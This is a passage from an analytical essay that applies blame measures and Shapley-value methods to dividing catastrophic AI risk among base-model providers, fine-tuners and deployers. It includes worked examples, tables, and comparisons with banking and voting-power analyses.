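A degree of responsibility applies to an event that has already happened and whose facts are known. To use it in advance, an analyst has to list the ways events could unfold, give each a probability, and average each actor's degree of responsibility across them, weighted by probability. Chockler and Halpern call this average the *degree of blame*. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

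Their "blame" is narrower than the everyday word because it excludes intentions. It also depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. If a doctor does not know that a drug is deadly for people with high blood pressure, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but high based on those a competent doctor would have held. A developer that skipped its safety tests would raise the same issue.

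In Example 1, suppose that the developer of the first system has degree 1 whenever a catastrophe follows. Each developer's average degree is then 29.76%, and the three averages add up to the total risk of 89.28%. But a degree of 1 relies on a world in which Suzy does not throw, Billy throws accurately, and Billy's rock still misses. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such worlds as unreasonable, which lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. In the race, the first developer would then have degree 1/2 if one rival would also have succeeded and 1/3 if both would have. If the rivals' systems would also have been misaligned, each developer's average falls to 13.76%, and the sum to 41.28%.

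Averaging does not solve the problem in Example 2. If each portion of the risk is a separate kind of catastrophe, every company involved in a portion is decisive for it, so each company's average equals its last-in marginal contribution.

The analyst also needs more than a table of coalition risks because, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, the probabilities of different outcomes do not determine what would have happened in a particular case. In Example 1, suppose the first system is misaligned and a rival would have built its own soon afterward. If alignment is equally hard for everyone, the rival's system would have been misaligned too. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of aligning its system, the rival's would have been aligned one time in ten. Both assumptions produce the same coalition risks, because only the first system determines the outcome. But removing the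 first developer would have prevented 9.7% of the catastrophes under the first assumption and 18.7% under the second.

### From group blame to individual blame

Another approach, in Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), starts with the group. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. All of the fishermen overfish because each expects at least ten others to do so. An earlier definition measured a person's blame by how much they could have lowered the probability of harm, and reduced it according to how much they would have sacrificed by acting differently. Under that definition, each fisherman's blame is near zero, even though together they destroyed the fishery.

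Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same idea to groups:

group blame = reduction in probability × (1 − extra cost / weight)

A group's blame for a harm depends on how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated on something else, and on what coordinating would have cost. A weight sets how heavily that cost counts. If the group had several options, its blame is the highest that any of them gives. Fishermen who share no language, for example, have little blame because coordinating would have been so costly.

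If the three developers in Example 1 could have agreed to stop, at an extra cost of a quarter of the weight, their group blame is 0.8928 × 0.75, or 0.67. If no agreement was possible and at most one developer could have dropped out, at no cost, their group blame is only 0.029. By this measure, a developer that says it could not solve the problem alone, as Anthropic does, has a good excuse only if no agreement was possible.

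Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements for dividing a group's blame among its members. The members' shares must add up to the whole group's blame, and renaming people must not change the result. If someone adds more to the blame of every group in one scenario than in another, their share must be at least as large in the first scenario as in the second. Only the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to the group's blame over every order in which the members could join, meets all three requirements.

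One example of the result is a seven-member committee that rejects a bill all its members want to pass. Based on one no-voter's beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If she had thought that pressuring colleagues would be less effective, the committee's blame would have been lower, at 0.317, but hers would have risen to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more. Each of these divisions uses one person's beliefs and costs, so a regulator who combined several companies' own assessments of their blame could not expect the figures to add up to a common total.

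In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Mu and Najib extended this approach to agents that act at the same time with uncertain results. They begin with a version of the NESS test. To quantify responsibility, they hold fixed the actual behaviour of each coalition's members and calculate the lowest probability of harm that everyone else could have achieved. They then use the Shapley value to divide the result among the agents.

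In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. The crash would have been avoided if either car had stopped, but when the cars brake, one fails to stop 20% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12%. The car with the better brakes receives a 0.64 share of responsibility and the other 0.24, because failing to use good brakes makes more difference. The shares add up to 0.88 because the remaining 12% chance of a crash was unavoidable.

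This calculation uses probabilities throughout, so it also works before any harm occurs. In Example 1, the safest thing an outsider can do is not build, so Mu and Najib's values would be the coalition risks already in the table. Their values differ from the coalition risks when an actor can actively reduce the risk. If the deployer in Example 2 could add good filters, the calculation would use a deployer that adds them as the baseline, rather than an absent deployer.

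Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that interchangeable agents receive equal shares, and that an agent with no effect receives nothing. A simple case contradicts their further claim that an agent's share cannot fall when the outcome becomes broader. If X and Y both release models, each has a share of 1/2 in the outcome "both release", but X has a share of 0 in the broader outcome "Y releases".

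The paper shows that the memory needed to calculate the shares grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It also gives a method for finding strategies that no agent would want to change alone when each weighs its responsibility against its reward.

### Parfit's objection to shares

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that dividing a joint effect into shares is a mistake in "moral mathematics". In one of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten lives elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, each person's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth person decides by comparing shares, ten people die who could have been saved.

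In another example, rescuing a hundred miners takes four people and only four are available, but one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. If that person leaves, all hundred miners die. Counting only each rescuer's equal share would still favor leaving, because that share is twenty-five lives. Parfit concludes that people should compare the full consequences of acting and not acting, which is the with-and-without comparison.

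The same errors appear in Examples 1 and 2. Suppose a regulator can either close one developer in Example 1 or adopt a safeguard that lowers the total risk by 10 points. The developer's equal share of the risk is 29.76 points, which favours closing it, but closing it would remove only 2.88 points. In Example 2, B's equal share is 0.4 points, so a safeguard that removes 0.5 looks better than closing B, even though closing B would remove all 1.2.

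Parfit argues that people can act wrongly even when their individual acts make no difference. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed, each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes the death. He defines this group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This lets a critic condemn both actors without working out what percentage of the harm each is responsible for.

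Parfit's argument is convincing for choosing between actions. Neither that choice nor a judgment of wrongdoing requires shares that add up to 100%, but dividing a fixed amount does, such as a government's limit on total risk or the cost of a compensation fund that companies must jointly pay for. The philosopher David Cooper compared some collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, to which no single ingredient contributes a definite proportion. Even if Cooper is right, the parties involved can still agree on how to divide the limit or the cost.

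## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of arrival

A last-in contribution treats every actor as the last to arrive. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the earnings of players who cooperate in a game by giving each player the average of what they add over every possible order of arrival. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, applied his method to the risk of a banking crisis. They argue that stand-alone figures leave out how institutions affect one another, and that a single with-and-without comparison captures these effects only partly.

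### The formula and the two examples

Actor i's Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. Here n is the number of actors, |S| is the number in the coalition, and n! is the number of orders in which all n actors can arrive. The first bracket is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the actors who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The second bracket is the risk that i adds by joining S.

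Three companies can arrive in six orders. For Example 2, the table shows how many percentage points each company adds in each order.

| Order of arrival | B adds | F adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, F, D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, D, F | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| F, B, D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F, D, B | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D, B, F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D, F, B | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.233 |

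Every row adds up to 1.2, so the averages do too. B's share is a little over 0.6 points, or just over half the total, compared with 0.55 points when the last-in contributions were rescaled.

In Example 1, a developer adds 72 points if it arrives first, 14.4 if it arrives second and 2.88 if it arrives last. Each place is equally likely, so each developer's share is the average of these amounts, 29.76 points, and the three shares add up to 89.28.

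### Why no other rule meets the same conditions

Shapley derived the formula from four axioms, which *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) sets out. Full allocation requires the actors' shares to add up to the total risk. Symmetry requires equal shares for two actors who add the same risk to every coalition. An actor who never adds risk to any coalition must receive zero. Additivity requires an actor's share of two separate risks combined to equal the sum of its shares of each. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four.

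The proof relies on interaction terms. As Černý (2022) explains in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, any table of coalition risks breaks down into these terms, one for each group of actors. In Example 2, the positive terms are 0.2 points for B alone, 0.4 for B and F, 0.2 for B and D, and 0.4 for all three.

The axioms determine how each piece is divided. Companies outside the group add nothing to the piece, so they receive zero. The members are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, which must add up to the whole piece. By additivity, each company's total is the sum of its shares of the pieces. B receives all of the first piece, half of the second, half of the third and a third of the last, which comes to 0.633.

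The pieces can also be negative, as they are for substitutes. In Example 1 each developer has a piece of 72 points, each pair has one of −57.6, and the group of three has one of 46.08. A developer gets its own piece, half the piece of each of its two pairs, and a third of the group's piece, so it receives 72 − 57.6 + 15.36 = 29.76 points, as before.

### Are the axioms reasonable for risk?

Full allocation suits a regulator dividing a limit, but the resulting shares can mislead one deciding whom to remove. In the variation on Example 1 with one careful developer, that developer's Shapley share is 8.28 points, even though its departure would raise the total risk. A lone developer with even odds of alignment is dangerous, so the careful developer adds 40 points if it arrives first. This outweighs the reductions of 4.8 points if it arrives second and 10.35 if it arrives last. A charge based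 on this share could drive out a company whose presence lowers the total risk.

The zero axiom is hard to dispute, though whether a deployer that neglects to install good filters adds any risk depends on the baseline.

Symmetry is more controversial, because it takes no account of intent or knowledge. A developer's care affects its share only if it changes the risk. Two developers whose systems are equally dangerous get equal shares, even if one system is dangerous because its developer skipped the safety tests and the other is dangerous despite thorough testing.

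The base provider in Example 2 could object for a similar reason. If F did not exist, B's share would be 0.3 points and D's 0.1. F's arrival raises B's share to 0.633, even if B released its model carefully and had no say in what F did with it. Any two institutions always raise each other's shares by the same amount, here 0.333 points for B and F. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, count this in the method's favour. It is sensible when two companies need each other equally and are equally at fault. If F deliberately removed B's safeguards, the equal split describes causation at best and would be a poor measure of blame.

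Weighted versions of the Shapley value give up symmetry and keep the other properties. They treat actors unequally, so somebody has to justify the weights. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) traces these versions back to Shapley's doctoral dissertation.

Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. But dropping it may not change the shares. In 1985 H. P. Young replaced both additivity and the zero axiom with the requirement that an actor's share depend only on what that actor adds to each coalition. Together with full allocation and symmetry, this requirement leads to the same formula.

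Additivity is also more useful for risk than Serrano's comment suggests. Rescaling assigned B part of the 1.2 points of risk from D's separate activity. Under the Shapley value, combining the two risks leaves B's share at 0.633 and raises D's by exactly 1.2. This works when the combined risk is the sum of the two. Expected losses always add up, and small probabilities nearly do, but the average loss in the worst 1% of cases generally doesn't.

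### Worlds that never existed

The formula requires a risk value for every coalition, and most coalitions correspond to situations that nobody has observed. For example, F has never worked without a base model, and the AI industry has never consisted of only its two smallest developers.

Researchers who study software can often run the missing cases. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining what groups of AI agents do together, defines a coalition's value as the outcome when only its members are active. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) measured all 128 combinations of seven data sources. Nobody can switch companies on and off like this, so an analyst has to adopt a convention for assigning values to the missing cases.

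Example 2 uses the simplest one, entering zero for any coalition that could not make a working product. An analyst could instead assume that F and D would turn to the best available substitute for B's model. The table changes only the entry for the risk from F and D without B.

| Risk from F and D without B | B's share | F's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.417 | 0.317 |
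| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

B's share goes from the largest to the smallest, although nothing has changed in the world where all three companies are active. B's last-in contribution falls too. The last-in contributions of F and D do not depend on this entry, but their Shapley shares do. To be consistent, an analyst would also have to revise the entries for F alone and D alone, since each could use the rival model too.

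Because the Shapley value is additive, an analyst who doesn't know whether a substitute exists can still assign shares. Tarashev and colleagues recommend calculating the shares under each plausible risk model and averaging them, weighted by confidence in each model. An analyst who is 70% confident in the first row and 30% confident in the last would give B a share of 0.533 points.

Another convention is Mu and Najib's assumption that absent actors behave as safely as they can. The opposite may be more realistic for rival developers, because if one company leaves the race, the others might hire its staff and move faster.

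For risk measures based on the worst cases, the analyst must also decide how to define a subgroup's risk. Tarashev and colleagues compare two ways. The analyst can find the worst cases for each subgroup separately, which again means modelling worlds that never existed, or fix the worst cases for the whole system and count only the subgroup members' losses in those cases. With fixed worst cases, a bank adds the same amount in every order, so its share is its own expected loss in a crisis. Both definitions give the same total but different shares. Tarashev and colleagues recommend separate worst cases for measuring contributions to risk and fixed ones for setting insurance premiums. Fixing the worst cases avoids most of the guesswork, but it works because each bank has its own losses, whereas a pandemic caused by a chain of AI companies would not come with a separate loss for each company.

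Černý criticises ignoring unknown coalition values or setting them to zero, because the substitute may be far from the true value. He distinguishes coalitions that cannot form from those whose value is unknown, and for the latter he calculates the range of results consistent with the known values. Suppose an analyst of Example 2 knows only the three stand-alone risks and the total, and assumes that no interaction term is negative. B's share must then lie between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and F's and D's shares must each lie between 0 and 0.5.

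These ranges are too wide to support a precise charge, but they prove that B is responsible for at least a sixth of the risk. The assumption fails for rival developers because the interaction between substitutes is negative.

### From ten developers to thousands of fine-tuners

Ten developers can form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. A computer can easily average over those orders, but estimating the risk from each of the 1,023 nonempty coalitions is harder. Each additional actor doubles the number of coalitions, so a thousand fine-tuners could form about 10^301 of them.

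Some structures allow a shortcut. If all the actors are identical, symmetry gives each an equal part of the total and the analyst needs no other coalition. If the actors' risks are independent, Wei and Wei use an exact formula that needs only each actor's own probability:

φ_i = p_i × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − p_j t) dt, where the product covers every actor j other than i

We can understand it by letting each actor arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. When i arrives at time t, each other actor j is already present with probability t, and so has already caused the catastrophe with probability p_j × t. Actor i adds risk only if none of them has. Averaging i's added risk over all arrival times and multiplying by the 90% chance of misalignment gives the 29.76 points of Example 1.

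Wei and Wei apply the formula to a web server, a database server and a sensor, which an attacker compromises with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The chance that at least one is compromised is 72.2%, and the sensor's share of that is 10.6 percentage points. If the database server's probability rises to 1/2, the sensor's share falls to 9.7 points, because when the sensor is compromised, the database server is more often compromised too.

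An actor's Shapley share can therefore shrink because others become more dangerous. The last-in contribution has the same defect, but to a much greater degree. When the other two developers in Example 1 raise their chances of success from 80% to 90%, the third developer's last-in contribution falls by three quarters, while its Shapley share falls by about a tenth, from 29.76 points to 26.64.

Perfectly correlated risks also have an exact solution, which Littlechild and Owen worked out in 1973 for sharing the cost of an airport runway. Airlines need runways of different lengths, and the longest one serves them all. Suppose three developers have stand-alone risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, and anything that makes a safer developer's system fail also makes the more dangerous ones fail. The largest risk then includes the others, as the longest runway does, so the total is 4%. All three developers split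 the first percentage point equally, the two more dangerous ones split the second, and the most dangerous one is assigned the remaining two. Their shares are 0.33, 0.83 and 2.83 percentage points.

Without such a structure, analysts usually sample. They draw an order at random, add the actors one at a time, record what each adds, and average over many draws. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give a number of orders that is sufficient for one actor:

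m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the difference between the most and the least that the actor can add, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ten developers like those in Example 1, r is about 72 points. To be 95% sure of coming within one point, an analyst needs to sample about 9,600 orders. Sampling is not worthwhile for ten developers, since there are only 1,023 risks to estimate. With twenty developers there are over a million coalitions, and the same 9,600 orders include at most 192,000 of them.

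Actual errors are often smaller than the formula gives. On its seven data sources, *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* found a typical worst error of 0.00086 after 3,000 orders. Maleki and colleagues also propose sampling separately from groups of similar coalitions to reduce the error. To reduce computation, one can stop adding actors once the risk is close to the total and count the remaining additions as zero. This works well for rival developers, because three of them bring the risk in Example 1 to within one percentage point of its 90% ceiling. It helps little in a supply chain, where the largest additions often come last.

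Small shares are harder to estimate. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) notes that to guarantee a percentage error, the analyst must shrink ε in proportion to the share. For a fine-tuner whose share is 0.001 points but who could add as much as 0.4 points in some orders, estimating the share to within 10% would take about 30 million orders by the formula above. Wei and Wei found the same problem in a test with 100 independent actors, whose true shares ranged from 0.0012 to 0.019. After 100,000 sampled orders, the largest error was 0.00079, about two thirds of the smallest share. The exact formula needed less than a thousandth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

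When the actors are numerous, small and independent, their shares are almost proportional to their stand-alone risks. If a thousand fine-tuners each have a risk of 0.01% and one more has a risk of 0.1%, each one's share is about 95% of its stand-alone risk. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives an approximation for a similar problem, the value of one dataset among a growing number of others. But fine-tuners who start from the same base model probably aren't independent, because they inherit its flaws. A regulator might do better to group similar fine-tuners and estimate the risk for different numbers of them.

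Sampling more orders does not improve the risk estimates themselves. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) separates sampling error from error in the coalition values by sampling orders within a larger calculation in which those values also vary. For AI companies, the error in the risk estimates is likely to be far larger than the sampling error.

### The chance of being the pivotal actor

Political scientists use the Shapley value to measure voting power. A coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to pass a bill and 0 otherwise, so a party adds value only if its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Its Shapley value is the chance that it is the pivotal party when the parties arrive in a random order.

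Serrano gives several examples of a parliament with 100 seats, where a bill needs 51 votes. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, each large party's Shapley value is 0.3 and each small party's is 0.1, ten times its share of the seats. If the parties have 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1 seats, the party with five seats is as powerful as each of the two large ones, and the three smallest have no power.

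A catastrophe can have a threshold too. Suppose that defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks fail once criminals control 51 units of computing capacity, and that six companies would supply the criminals with 100 units, divided in the same proportions as the seats in one of Serrano's two parliaments. The Shapley value would assign a company that supplies a single unit a tenth of the risk under one parliament's proportions and none under the other's.

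The same interpretation applies to probabilities. Each piece of Example 2 can stand for a kind of catastrophe that happens once a particular group of companies is active. B's share is then a 0.633% annual chance that a catastrophe happens and B is the company whose arrival made it possible. Dividing each company's share by the total risk gives its chance of being pivotal if a catastrophe happens, which is 53% for B, 28% for F and 19% for D.

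Those percentages assume that the companies arrive in random order. Reliability engineers have a similar measure, the Barlow–Proschan index, which is the probability that a given component's failure is the one that causes the system to fail. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that it equals the Shapley value when the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution. If the lifetimes are dependent, the two agree only under further conditions, which *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011) derives. The companies in a supply chain don't arrive at random, because the base model has to exist before anyone can fine-tune or deploy it. If they always arrive in the order B, F, D, the deployer is pivotal in half of all catastrophes, not 19%.

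## Adapting Shapley shares to a chain of providers, fine-tuners and deployers

Four of the six orders of arrival in Example 2 begin with the fine-tuner F or the deployer D, which is impossible in a supply chain. The plain Shapley value still includes these orders, and they account for 0.567 of the 0.633 points that the base-model provider B receives.

Game theorists have adapted the Shapley value to hierarchies in two ways. One leaves out orders in which the actors could not have joined, and the other gives some actors a veto over others. The two can give opposite results for a chain of companies.

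### Counting only the possible orders

In *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, Faigle and Kern (1992) average only over orders that respect a *precedence constraint*, a rule that one actor can arrive only after certain others. In Example 2, B must arrive before F and D, which leaves two orders. In the order B, F, D, the companies add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points. In the order B, D, F, they add 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 points. The average shares are 0.2 for B, 0.6 for F and 0.4 for D.

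The shares still add up to 1.2, but B's is now less than a third of its plain Shapley share. The plain Shapley value splits each interaction term equally among the companies that produce it, while the precedence rule gives the whole term to the company that completes the group. B always arrives first, so it keeps only the 0.2 points it creates alone. F receives all of the 0.4 points that require B and F, and D receives all of the 0.2 that require B and D. F and D split the 0.4 points that require all three companies, because each completes the chain in one of the two possible orders.

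With this rule, the analyst also doesn't need to estimate the risk from F and D without B. Raising that estimate from 0 to 1.0 cut B's plain Shapley share from 0.633 to 0.3, but under the rule B's share is 0.2 whatever the estimate. This helps only if the constraint is true. If F and D could have used a rival's base model, they could have started before B, and the analyst has no reason to drop the orders in which they do.

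B would favour the precedence rule, while F and D would prefer the plain Shapley value. F and D would disagree about how strict the rule should be, because if F always finishes before D starts, only the order B, F, D remains, so F's share falls to 0.4 and D's rises to 0.6.

### Permission instead of order

*Games with Permission Structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991 discussion paper; journal article 1992) studies games in which some players need permission from others. In its opening example, a seller values an object at $10 and two buyers value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley value gives the seller $21.67, the first buyer $1.67 and the second buyer $6.67. The example then changes so that the first buyer legally owns the object and the seller has only the right to use it. Because the seller now needs the first buyer's permission, the seller and the first buyer receive $13.33 each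 and the second buyer receives $3.33.

A *permission structure* lists who needs whose permission. For each coalition, the analyst removes every member who lacks a required permission and records the value of the members who remain. The actors' shares are the ordinary Shapley values calculated from these revised values.

Giving B a veto over F and D in Example 2 changes nothing, because they already create no risk without B. But if D also needs F's permission, perhaps because F licenses the finished model and forbids D to use any other, the coalition of B and D carries only B's own risk of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The shares become 0.6 for B, 0.4 for F and 0.2 for D, whereas the fixed order B, F, D gives 0.2 to B, 0.4 to F and 0.6 to D.

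| Rule | B | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Shapley value, or B's permission required | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| B arrives first, F and D in either order | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fixed order B, F, D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| F needs B's permission, D needs both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The exact reversal is a coincidence of the numbers, but its direction follows from a property of the permission value. An actor receives at least as much as anyone who needs its permission, provided that adding an actor never lowers the total. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) lists this among the properties that define the permission value.

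The permission value also drops Shapley's axiom that an actor who adds nothing receives nothing. An actor is sure to receive zero only if everyone it controls also adds nothing. Suppose D runs on the servers of a cloud company whose contract lets it shut D down. D could have rented equally good servers elsewhere, so the cloud company adds no risk. If D needs the cloud company's permission as well as B's, the cloud company still receives 0.167 points, the same as D. B receives 0.567 points and F receives 0.3.

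Whether that is fair depends on what the charge is for. A regulator that wants companies to use their power to stop dangerous customers has a reason to charge the cloud company. But if the shares are meant to measure how much risk each company creates, the cloud company's share should be zero rather than 0.167 points, because it adds no risk. The charge would also give cloud companies a reason to delete the shutdown clause from their contracts.

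### Which end of the chain should pay

One reason to charge B is that no risk arises without it, which makes B what game theorists call a *necessary player*. Algaba and van den Brink show that under the permission value, a necessary player receives at least as much as anyone else, again provided that nobody's arrival lowers the total. The plain Shapley value has the same property. The precedence rule does not, and it gives B the smallest share of the three. Charging B is also practical, because one decision by B can remove the risk from every chain built on its model, while a regulator that relies on deployers has to supervise each of them.

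The weakness of this argument is that many things are necessary. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) announced a paper in *AI & Ethics* that applies similar reasoning to income. The paper uses Shapley values to separate what AI developers contribute to their models, such as fine-tuning, from what others contribute, such as algorithms and public training data. Mulligan concludes that AI companies plausibly deserve only a small part of their income, and proposes a tax that depends on how capable their systems are.

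If the public earns part of the income because its data was necessary, the same arithmetic gives it part of the risk. Suppose public data counts as a fourth actor in Example 2 and nothing works without it. The plain Shapley value then gives 0.4 points each to the data and to B, 0.233 to F and 0.167 to D. That assigns a third of the risk to millions of people who wrote web pages, and a regulator cannot sensibly charge them for it. Under a precedence rule that puts the data first, the data receives no share of the risk and the companies' shares stay at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4.

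The argument for charging the last party able to prevent the harm is that it gives that party the right incentive. When D decides whether to launch, the specialised model already exists, and launching would raise the risk from 0.6% to 1.2%. The fixed order assigns D exactly that difference. If the regulator charges the full social cost of each point of risk, D will launch only when the launch is worth more than the expected harm it adds. D also knows more than B about who will use the product and for what.

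But the fixed order gives the right incentive only to D. F pays for 0.4 points although its withdrawal would remove 0.8, and B pays for 0.2 although its withdrawal would remove all 1.2. B could release a dangerous model, pay for little of the risk, and leave the rest to its customers, who are often smaller and less able to find the model's flaws.

It is also not obvious who comes last. If B publishes its model for anyone to download, it has no control after the release, and D has the last chance to prevent harm. If B runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it can cut off D at any time. A regulator that orders the companies by their last chance to act would then put B last and assign it all 1.2 points, while one that orders them by when they started would assign it 0.2.

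### Giving some orders more weight than others

A precedence constraint either allows an order or excludes it, but an analyst can also weight each order by how likely it is. The Bank of England working paper *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012) does this for bank failures, with a method Shapley published in 1977.

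In their model, a crisis begins when the failed banks together hold more than a set fraction of the banking system's assets. The bank whose failure crosses that threshold is pivotal. A bank's share is the fraction of possible shocks in which it is pivotal, so the shares add up to 1.

The shocks differ in how heavily they fall on domestic or foreign assets, and every split between the two is equally likely. For each split, the order in which the banks fail depends on how exposed they are relative to their capital. Some orders never occur. For example, if two banks hold the same mix of assets, the one with more capital for its size cannot fail first, unless something like fraud brings it down.

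The paper's main example has three banks and a threshold of one half:

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic assets | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Foreign assets | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Capital | 30 | 17 | 20 |
| Fraction of all assets | 44.8% | 20.7% | 34.5% |
| Share when all orders are equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share with the model's orders | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

No bank holds half the assets, but any two together do, so the second bank to fail is always pivotal. As the shock moves from purely foreign to purely domestic, the order of failure changes from 3, 2, 1 to 3, 1, 2, then to 1, 3, 2 and then to 1, 2, 3. Bank 2 never fails first. It fails second, and is therefore pivotal, in the most one-sided shocks, foreign or domestic, which make up 42% of the total.

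Bank 2 therefore has the largest share, even though it is the smallest of the three, has the most capital for its size and holds the most balanced mix of assets. Garratt and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. Their measure depends on which failure tips the system into crisis, not on how likely each bank is to fail. A very weak bank can have a low share because it fails before the system is near the threshold.

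The shares are also unstable. With a threshold of 20%, the first failure is always enough to cause a crisis, so Bank 2's share drops to zero. If the threshold stays at 50% but a heavily indebted fourth bank joins, the shares become 0.79, 0.21, 0 and 0. Bank 1's share more than doubles although its balance sheet has not changed, and the new bank's share is zero.

Garratt and colleagues justify charging only the pivotal bank by arguing that if the government pays for a bailout only once the threshold is crossed, the failure that crosses it triggers the cost. They also describe a version in which the damage grows gradually between two thresholds, so several banks can share the charge for one crisis.

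Weighted orders could also make the precedence rule less rigid. Suppose F starts after B's release three times in four, F has already collected its dangerous data the other time, and D always comes last. B and F then receive 0.3 points each and D receives 0.6. The weights are hard to find, however. Garratt and colleagues calculate theirs from balance sheets and an assumed distribution of shocks. Release dates in the AI industry show only the order that occurred, and nobody has a comparable model of the other possible orders.

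### Companies under one owner

Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to actors who belong to groups, such as companies with a common owner. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the *Owen value* as a two-step calculation. The groups first divide the total as if each were a single actor, then each group's members divide its share. This is the same as averaging over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

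If B and D merge in Example 2, four such orders remain, because F can no longer arrive between them. B's share is then 0.6 points and D's is 0.2. Their combined share falls from 0.867 to 0.8, and F's rises from 0.333 to 0.4, although F has done nothing new and the total risk is still 1.2.

Merging B and D changes how the companies divide the 0.4 points that require all three. As separate companies, B and D together receive two thirds of those points. After the merger, they count as one of two parties and receive half, which accounts for the whole drop of 0.067.

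Two developers in Example 1 would also lower their joint share by merging, even if they kept both projects running. The merged company adds 86.4 points if it arrives first and 17.28 if it arrives second, so its share is 51.84, compared with the two developers' combined 59.52 before the merger. The remaining developer's share rises from 29.76 to 37.44.

Mergers do not always have this effect. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, shows that the result depends on how the other actors affect the complementarity between the two that merge. In Example 2, B and D together create 0.2 points more than they do separately if F is absent, and 0.6 more if F is present. F makes them stronger complements, so merging lowers their joint share. In Example 1, the third developer makes the other two weaker substitutes for each other, so merging lowers their joint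 share too.

The opposite happens if a catastrophe requires any two of three companies' models. Each company's share is then a third of the risk. If two of them merge, they can cause the catastrophe alone and the remaining company adds nothing, so their combined share rises from two thirds of the risk to all of it.

The Owen value does not protect outsiders from these changes, because a group's total always equals the Shapley share it would have as a single actor (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025, *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*). The Owen value only adds a way to divide that total inside the group.

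A regulator who does not want mergers to affect the charges could treat each project as an actor, whoever owns it, and bill each owner for the sum of its projects' shares. The merged developer in Example 1 would then still have 59.52 points. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate project, and companies could respond by dividing their work differently.

Under the precedence rule, a merged company gains even more. If B and D merge and the regulator lets the merged company arrive first, their joint share falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and F's rises to 0.8. A base-model provider could therefore buy its deployer to reduce the deployer's charge, which would increase the charge to an independent fine-tuner. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep a separate place in the order for each part of the merged company.

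### One base model, thousands of fine-tunes

A popular base model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions. Some are near duplicates, and others create risks of their own. The provider's share depends heavily on which kind they are and on whether the analyst groups them.

Take duplicates first. Suppose several fine-tuners in Example 2 publish versions with the same dangerous skills, so that one version creates as much risk as all of them together. The total stays at 1.2, but the plain Shapley shares change:

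| Identical fine-tunes | B | All fine-tuners together | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.042 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.0004 | 0.300 |

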